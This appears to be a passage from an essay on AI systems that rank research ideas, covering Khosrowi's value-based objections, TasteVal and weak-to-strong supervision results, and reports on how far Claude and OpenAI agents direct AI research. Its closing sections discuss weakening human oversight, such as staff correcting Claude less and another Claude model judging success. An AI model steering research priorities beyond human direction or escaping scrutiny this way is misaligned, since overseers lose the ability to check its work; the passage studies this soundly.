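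Khosrowi describes the step from "this is likely" to "we recommend this" as a naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what should happen from what does happen. Recommending unlikely ideas has the same problem. He discusses a system by Sourati and Evans that looks for hypotheses scientists would probably miss, and points out that being easy to miss doesn't make an idea good either.

Expert ratings raise a similar difficulty. For a system called SciMuse, Gu and Krenn had 110 research group leaders rate how interesting 4,400 AI-generated ideas were, then trained models to predict the ratings. But an idea may interest a group leader because it is easy to fund.

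Khosrowi considers a recommendation good only if its users know which values it reflects, their community accepts those values, and following the recommendation promotes them. Few human panels would meet these conditions. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and a reviewer's private reasons can be as obscure as a model's.

A predictor has an advantage over a panel here because its developers have to specify the label it predicts. Researchers can also change one detail of a proposal and compare the two scores, which is hard to do with a panel that remembers the first version. These tests partly answer Khosrowi's objection, but they reveal a hidden preference only if somebody thinks to look for it, and people still have to decide whether the preference is a good one.

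### Novelty and shared mistakes

Khosrowi worries that predictors may be good at combining familiar ideas but poor at finding new ways to think about a problem. He notes that critics have disputed earlier claims of machine discovery. The developers of A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets, but other scientists doubted that any were new.

Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, has produced more encouraging results. Biologists at Imperial College London asked it about gene transfer in bacteria, and its top hypothesis matched a mechanism they had confirmed but not yet published. This shows that it can reach an idea people have already had. The biologists also said that some of its other leading hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories. That is better evidence of expansion, though it comes from a single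 group.

People also mostly combine familiar ideas. None of the human experts' submissions in TasteVal contained a new structural component. Khosrowi replies to such comparisons that automation spreads a fault more widely.

Suppose three funders each have a 70% chance of rejecting a good but unusual proposal. If their panels decide independently, all three will reject it 34% of the time. If they all use one predictor with the same rejection rate, that figure is 70%. Real panels share some tastes, so their figure would lie in between. To match three independent panels, the shared predictor would have to reject such proposals about half as often as each panel does.

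Khosrowi also accepts that faults may be easier to correct in software than in people. One correction to the shared predictor would reach all three funders. His argument is therefore much weaker against funders who use different predictors, or who use one for only part of their budget.

### Aims that change during research

The hardest part of the dispute is about values, a concern Khosrowi raises. Choosing to study one disease instead of another involves a judgement about whose suffering to relieve first, and no record of citations or test scores can settle that. On one view he describes, science aims at knowledge of any kind, so machines that find it faster should perhaps set as much of the agenda as possible. On the other, science aims at knowledge that matters to people, who discover what matters as the research goes on, so they have to stay heavily involved. He doesn't take a position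 on whether only people can decide what is significant.

One answer is to let people set the goals and have the system recommend how to reach them. Khosrowi gives four reasons for doubt:

- Goals often change during research. Machine-learning researchers took up different definitions of fairness as their work revealed problems of bias.
- The system's recommendations may reflect other values that its users can't see.
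- Competition for publications and funding tempts people to accept a recommendation without much thought.
- Existing systems don't let users specify their values, with the possible exception of the AI co-scientist, which accepts detailed descriptions of a problem.

A project's value also depends on what other research is under way. Suppose two nearly identical vaccine trials score 9.0 and 8.9, and a cheap diagnostic test scores 7.0. Funding the two highest-scoring projects would pay for nearly the same trial twice. Each score may be right on its own, but the second trial is worth much less once the first has funding.

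A developer could add the list of funded projects and the funder's aims to the predictor's input. But nobody can list questions that haven't been asked yet, and one surprising result can make such a question the most important in the field. A system that looked for these questions and revised its own aims would be doing a researcher's job. It would also be much harder to check than a ranker, because there would be no fixed aim to check it against.

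Defenders of a narrow ranker can reply that people can revise the goal between rounds, and that most of the work happens between revisions. In TasteVal, where the problem is fixed, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's score with less than half the computing time, and Jaffe and Sherburn put its cost per run at about a thirtieth of the experts' average.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a broader version of this argument. It claims that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so automation would speed up research even if Claude never learned to choose problems well. In one project, people chose the question of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rubric. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct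 answers. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Although the agents scored very well on the rubric, people still had to find out whether it measured what they wanted.

A rough calculation shows how much a good ranker could make up for a badly chosen question. Suppose a project's value is the worth of its question multiplied by the progress made on it. Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3, so if progress grew in proportion to computing time, it could match the expert while working on a question worth only 43% as much. But its final improvement was only 1.14 times the expert's, and by that measure a question worth 12% less would cancel the advantage. The ranker therefore helps most when a laboratory has other good experiments to run in the time it saves.

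A narrow ranker can provide much of the benefit while the goal stays the same. It helps least when people change the goal, because they may have no recorded outcomes for the new one.

Models may also get better at some of the choices that people now make. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had made an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for its best model in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to the researchers, since it picked moments when they had gone wrong. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation, which is a much smaller decision than what to investigate.

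### Who sets priorities at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies report that people still direct their research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says its staff still choose the research priorities and which ideas to pursue, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

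OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its coding agents produce. This is weak evidence that people set priorities, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines. A researcher may also choose a direction after reading an agent's analysis, which would probably not count as planning by the agent.

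Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, Claude would also identify the problem without human involvement. Anthropic says Claude has not reached AL5 in any area it measured.

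The 26% therefore measures how much work Claude does after somebody has asked for it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the same figure, but a reader could take "drives" to mean that Claude chooses the direction. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

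METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion about human control after investigating Anthropic's research for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as a research assistant, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

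Even if people make every final decision, they may come to rely on a model's advice. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. The company takes this as a sign that Claude's code has improved, which is plausible because success rates also rose. But another Claude model judged success, and staff would also make fewer corrections if they checked Claude's work less carefully.
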